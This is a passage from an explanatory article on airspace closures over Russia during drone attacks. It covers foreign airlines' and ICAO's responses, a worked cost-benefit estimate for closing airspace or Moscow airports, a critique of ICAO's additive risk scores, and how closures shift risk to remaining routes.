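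Most of these airlines kept flying to Russia. But Air Tanzania suspended its Moscow route on 4 September after what it called a routine risk assessment, according to Hindustan Times' *Russian airspace tense after Zelensky's big warning, foreign airline suspends flights* (2026). Pegasus cancelled some flights for "technical and operational" reasons and said others were running as scheduled. Ukraine's infrastructure minister asked ICAO to ban flights to Russia, but ICAO only urged its members to protect civil aircraft, without naming a country. Sybiha said in Interfax-Ukraine's *Sybiha* that ICAO also passed Ukraine's warning on to all its members. *Drone Alerts Are Disrupting Flights Across Russia. Foreign Airlines Keep Flying Anyway* (Beardsworth, 2026) reported that foreign airlines were still flying to Russia in late November despite the disruption.

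### What a closure costs

Whether a closure is worth its cost depends a good deal on how long it lasts and whether flights can go around. Suppose, for illustration, that a detour around eastern Ukraine had cost each of 160 airliners $5,000, or $800,000 a day in total, and that losing an airliner costs $2 billion, including a value for the lives lost. The closure would pay for itself if the chance of a shootdown on any given day were above 0.04%, or one shootdown in almost seven years of such days. Closing the airspace would therefore have been sensible even if a shootdown seemed quite unlikely.

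Flights to a capital cannot go around it. Suppose closing Moscow's airports stopped 400 flights a day at $50,000 each. The closure would cost $20 million a day and be worthwhile only if the chance of a shootdown exceeded 1% a day, or between three and four airliners a year. A closure of a few hours that stopped 20 flights would cost $1 million and be worthwhile if the risk during those hours exceeded 0.05%. On these figures, Russia's short closures are better value than a permanent one, provided that controllers clear the area before anyone fires. A foreign airline can reasonably be more cautious than the airport, because it would lose only a small part of its business by leaving.

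ICAO's scoring method handles this tradeoff less well. It rates likelihood, consequences and remaining vulnerability from 1 to 10 each and adds them up. A barely plausible attack on unprotected airliners might score 2 + 10 + 10 = 22, which counts as medium-high risk. Because the scores are added, a low likelihood cannot cancel out a disaster, which fits the precautionary approach. But an almost certain attack in closed airspace could score 10 + 10 + 1 = 21, also medium-high, even though hardly any airliners would be there. ICAO does say the ranking requires some judgment.

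Closures also move risk elsewhere, because detours crowd the remaining routes and aircraft need more fuel. An airliner that remains in closed airspace may be in more danger than before, because crews who know about the closure will expect every contact to be military. In the earlier example, removing the 180 airliners raises the base rate from 1% to 10%, so a crew would need much less evidence to fire. Controllers therefore have to account for every airliner, including any that turn back with an emergency, before commanders tell their crews that the sky is clear of airliners.
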